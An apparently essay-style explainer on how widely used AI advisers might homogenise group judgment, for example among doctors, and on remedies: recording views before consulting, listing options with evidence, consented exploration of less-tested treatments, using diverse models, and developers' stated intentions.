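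Wu and O'Connor also want companies to share their results. In one model, a small group that reads everyone's results but publishes none of its own finds the truth more often than it would if it shared them. The others have less evidence, so they spend longer testing doubtful options, and the secretive group learns from those tests. A doctor who uses an AI adviser to draw on the public record but reports nothing back is in a similar position. One proposed remedy is to let companies keep results private for a fixed period and then make them publish.

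They object that limiting communication slows learning even on easy problems, risks splitting people into lasting camps and goes against the scientific norm of sharing. But they make an exception for short, planned separations. In the Event Horizon Telescope project, four teams each used their own method to make an image of the same black hole, and compared images only afterwards. This kept one team's mistakes from spreading to the others. The separation provided independent checks on one answer, which is different from continuing to pursue rival theories.

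### How general is the principle?

Paul Smaldino and his co-authors argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that any mechanism that extends transient diversity will improve the solution a group finally agrees on. They find this pattern in six families of models, including Zollman's, NK landscapes and models of biological evolution. Some mechanisms widen the search, such as adding members who search in different ways, while others slow the spread of solutions. In one NK simulation, simulated people reached better solutions when they failed to copy up to half of the choices they meant to.

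The principle is partly true by definition. Smaldino and his co-authors call variety transient only if it doesn't last long enough to prevent agreement, so a mechanism that makes variety last too long isn't a counterexample. They also list exceptions, mainly easy problems and groups whose members want different things, and variety always slows a group down. The evidence from people is mixed. In one experiment, teams whose members differed moderately in thinking style did better than teams whose members were very similar or very different.

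Their most useful observation for AI advice is that combining mechanisms doesn't simply add their benefits, as Zollman found with sparse links and stubborn members. A group that can get its members to try different things therefore has less reason to restrict what they tell each other.

### Judging first and asking afterwards

Before consulting an AI, a doctor can write down her own answer, her reasons and how sure she is, and keep the note where colleagues can see it. She then asks the AI and makes her decision. The note preserves what she thought before the advice influenced her.

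In the marble game with eleven people, the majority of guesses made before hearing the shared adviser is right 96% of the time, compared with 76% for the majority of final guesses. If people keep both guesses, each person can act on the second while the group counts the first.

There is little direct evidence that this works outside such games. Everyone in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment stated a leaning first, so we can't tell from their results whether that step helped. Writing down a view probably doesn't keep it from changing, either, since the opinions that Williams-Ceci's team recorded weeks beforehand still shifted. But even if members changed their minds, the group would still have a record of their independent views.

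The doctor should probably not show her note to the AI, because people in Batista and Griffiths's experiment rarely found the hidden rule when a chatbot chose examples to fit their guess.

The note should also include facts that her colleagues may not have. Smaldino and his co-authors describe a 1985 experiment in which students chose a candidate for a post. They mostly discussed information that others had already shared, so facts known to only some of them didn't change the choice. If ten doctors have asked the same AI, they may spend their meeting discussing its answer.

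This habit takes a few minutes per question, and that time is wasted on simple facts or on subjects the doctor knows nothing about. It also produces no new evidence if all ten doctors write down different opinions and then follow the same advice.

### Several options, each with its evidence

When a question is still open, an adviser could list the competing treatments, the trials behind each one and the results that would settle the question. Naming the trials would also help doctors avoid counting the same one twice.

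Existing studies look more at the number of options than at the evidence that comes with each one. Writers in Doshi and Hauser's study did better with several options than with one, as did the simulated firms in Almirall and Tucci's, but neither study tested people weighing evidence on a factual question.

Listing the options doesn't by itself lead people to try different ones. If the adviser tells all ten doctors that the old treatment has a 60% chance of being better, they will all still prescribe it and learn nothing more about the alternative, even though they know it exists.

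The options may also differ less than they seem to. In *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, Arman (2026) had five copies of a language model discuss a false claim, such as that eating only lemons cures cancer, and gave them the correct facts partway through. In some discussions, when the replies became too similar, each copy received an instruction to find a different flaw in the group's view.

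| Model | Discussions that rejected the false claim, without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 43.9% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.1% | 26.1% |

Both models' replies became more varied after the message. But in a small sample of those replies, 94% of Gemini's kept the false claim and explained it in a new way, compared with 24% of GPT-4o mini's. Giving the copies of GPT-4o mini fixed personas for the whole discussion lowered the success rate to 35.8%.

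Fadel and colleagues tried three sets of instructions to keep model copies from drifting towards one opinion. These mostly delayed the loss of variety by about one round out of ten. Both studies used small models that talked to copies of themselves, so they are weak evidence about today's advisers and no evidence about people. But they are a reason to check whether an adviser's five options would lead a doctor to do five different things.

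Lists of options take longer to read, and they can make a settled question look open. For example, Wu and O'Connor see no reason to promote a variety of opinions on whether humans are warming the climate. Someone has to decide which options are still plausible, and if one adviser decides for everyone, everyone's list will leave out the same options.

### Different options for different users

An AI adviser could track how many users are testing each treatment. Until the evidence was clear, it would suggest the less-tested treatment to a few doctors and patients who had agreed to take part. Their results would go into a shared record. In this way, the adviser would do the job that Wu and O'Connor give to funders.

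A популar AI adviser would need only a small share of its users to volunteer to try a new treatment. Detecting a rise in the cure rate from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 patients on each treatment. Ten doctors who each treat ten patients a month would need 32 months to run a trial of that size. If each of OpenEvidence's 703,000 monthly users treated one suitable patient a month, the trial could finish in a month with one user in 440 trying the new treatment.

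If the new treatment cured only 45% of patients, the test would result in 80 fewer cures, but if it cured 55%, switching everyone to it would result in about 35,000 more cures every month. An adviser with enough users to make a whole profession act alike could therefore also test the alternatives with only a small average loss per user.

Support for this measure comes from theory and simulations, including simulations of randomized and personalized advisers. The simulations leave out users who forget to report their results and patients who object. In medicine, a principle called equipoise allows doctors to enrol patients in a trial only if they are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. Wu and O'Connor suggest that when experts disagree, each could test the treatment she already prefers. But doctors who prefer the new treatment may have different kinds of patients from doctors who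 prefer the old one, which would make the comparison less reliable than random assignment. Wu and O'Connor accept that testing the new treatment may be unethical if hardly anyone prefers it.

The adviser would also have to be open about what it was doing. Otherwise, a doctor who asks for the best treatment for her patient might instead get the one that is most useful to test, without knowing it.

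It is also hard to decide when to stop exploring. Wu and O'Connor imagine a drug that, used alone, does worse than the standard one, but does much better in combination with another therapy. Researchers who fairly tested the drug alone would reject it. On problems like this, a group needs to keep exploring some options even after it knows they are worse, because they may lead to something better. Researchers rarely know in advance whether they face such a problem.

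### Different models

A group could also spread its questions across several AI models. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so the group would need models that also differ in other ways, such as their training data.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether using more models slows the decline that can occur when models train on AI-written text. The experiment worked as follows:

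1. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model.
2. Each copy trained on its share and then wrote continuations of passages from Wikipedia.
3. They pooled and shuffled everything the copies had written and divided it equally among them as training text for the next round.
4. In each of ten rounds, they measured how well the copies predicted a separate set of real Wikipedia passages.

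The single model did best in the first round, when the training text was real and it had more of that text than any other model. That early lead kept its average score highest for two or three rounds, depending on the type of model. Over all ten rounds, the group of four models had the best average. The group of sixteen started badly because each model had so little text, but it improved over time. When Hodel and West extended one version of the experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising.

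With models almost three times as large, the best number over ten rounds rose from four to sixteen, the largest number tested. Replacing a tenth of the AI-written text with real text in each round narrowed the differences but barely changed which number was best.

Hodel and West offer two explanations. A model learns little from text it wrote itself, but another model's text may contain something new. And once the text has become poor, a model that trains on less of it degrades less. The second effect would help even if the copies were all alike, but Hodel and West report that the amount of text can't fully explain the results.

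The experiment shows that a test at the start can favour a single model that does worse later. Anyone choosing after the first round would have picked the single model, much as a doctor picks the treatment that looks best today. But we can't infer from it how many models a society should have. The models were tiny compared with current products and trained almost entirely on recycled text, and they were scored on how well they predicted Wikipedia, rather than on how many ideas they could offer or how often they were right.

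Hodel and West suggest that regulators first require more openness about how developers train their models, then monitor how similar the models are, and eventually subsidize specialized ones. Specialized models could make answers somewhat less accurate at first, as splitting the text did here.

### What developers say they intend

Anyone can write down a judgment before asking an AI, but the other measures depend largely on the companies that build the advisers. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Models should also approach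 questions objectively by default. A user can ask for a particular perspective, but a model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks the user would like it. If models follow this rule, they should be less likely to push users into separate camps.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on how far a model should go in questioning a user's choice. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help her reconsider, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as her decision. Mowshowitz objects that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. One such case could be whether to mention a neglected treatment to a doctor who hasn't asked about it.

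These rules concern one user at a time. A model could follow them perfectly with each of ten doctors, giving each an honest and objective case for the old treatment, and still leave nobody testing the new one. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic also addresses this wider effect, saying it wants its model to support people's own reasoning and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity.

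Both documents state intentions, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that OpenAI tested how well its models followed an earlier version, using sample prompts and a pilot study with more than 1,000 users. In August 2025, OpenAI found that people agreed about 80% of the time with how a model applying the Model Spec ranked different answers.

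Those tests measure whether models follow the rules and whether people agree with them, but not whether users think more independently or whether a million users consider more options than they otherwise would. Developers could begin to find out by using their conversation records to count how many different treatments a model recommends to different users for the same open question. To learn how many of those treatments anyone tests, they would also need users to report back.
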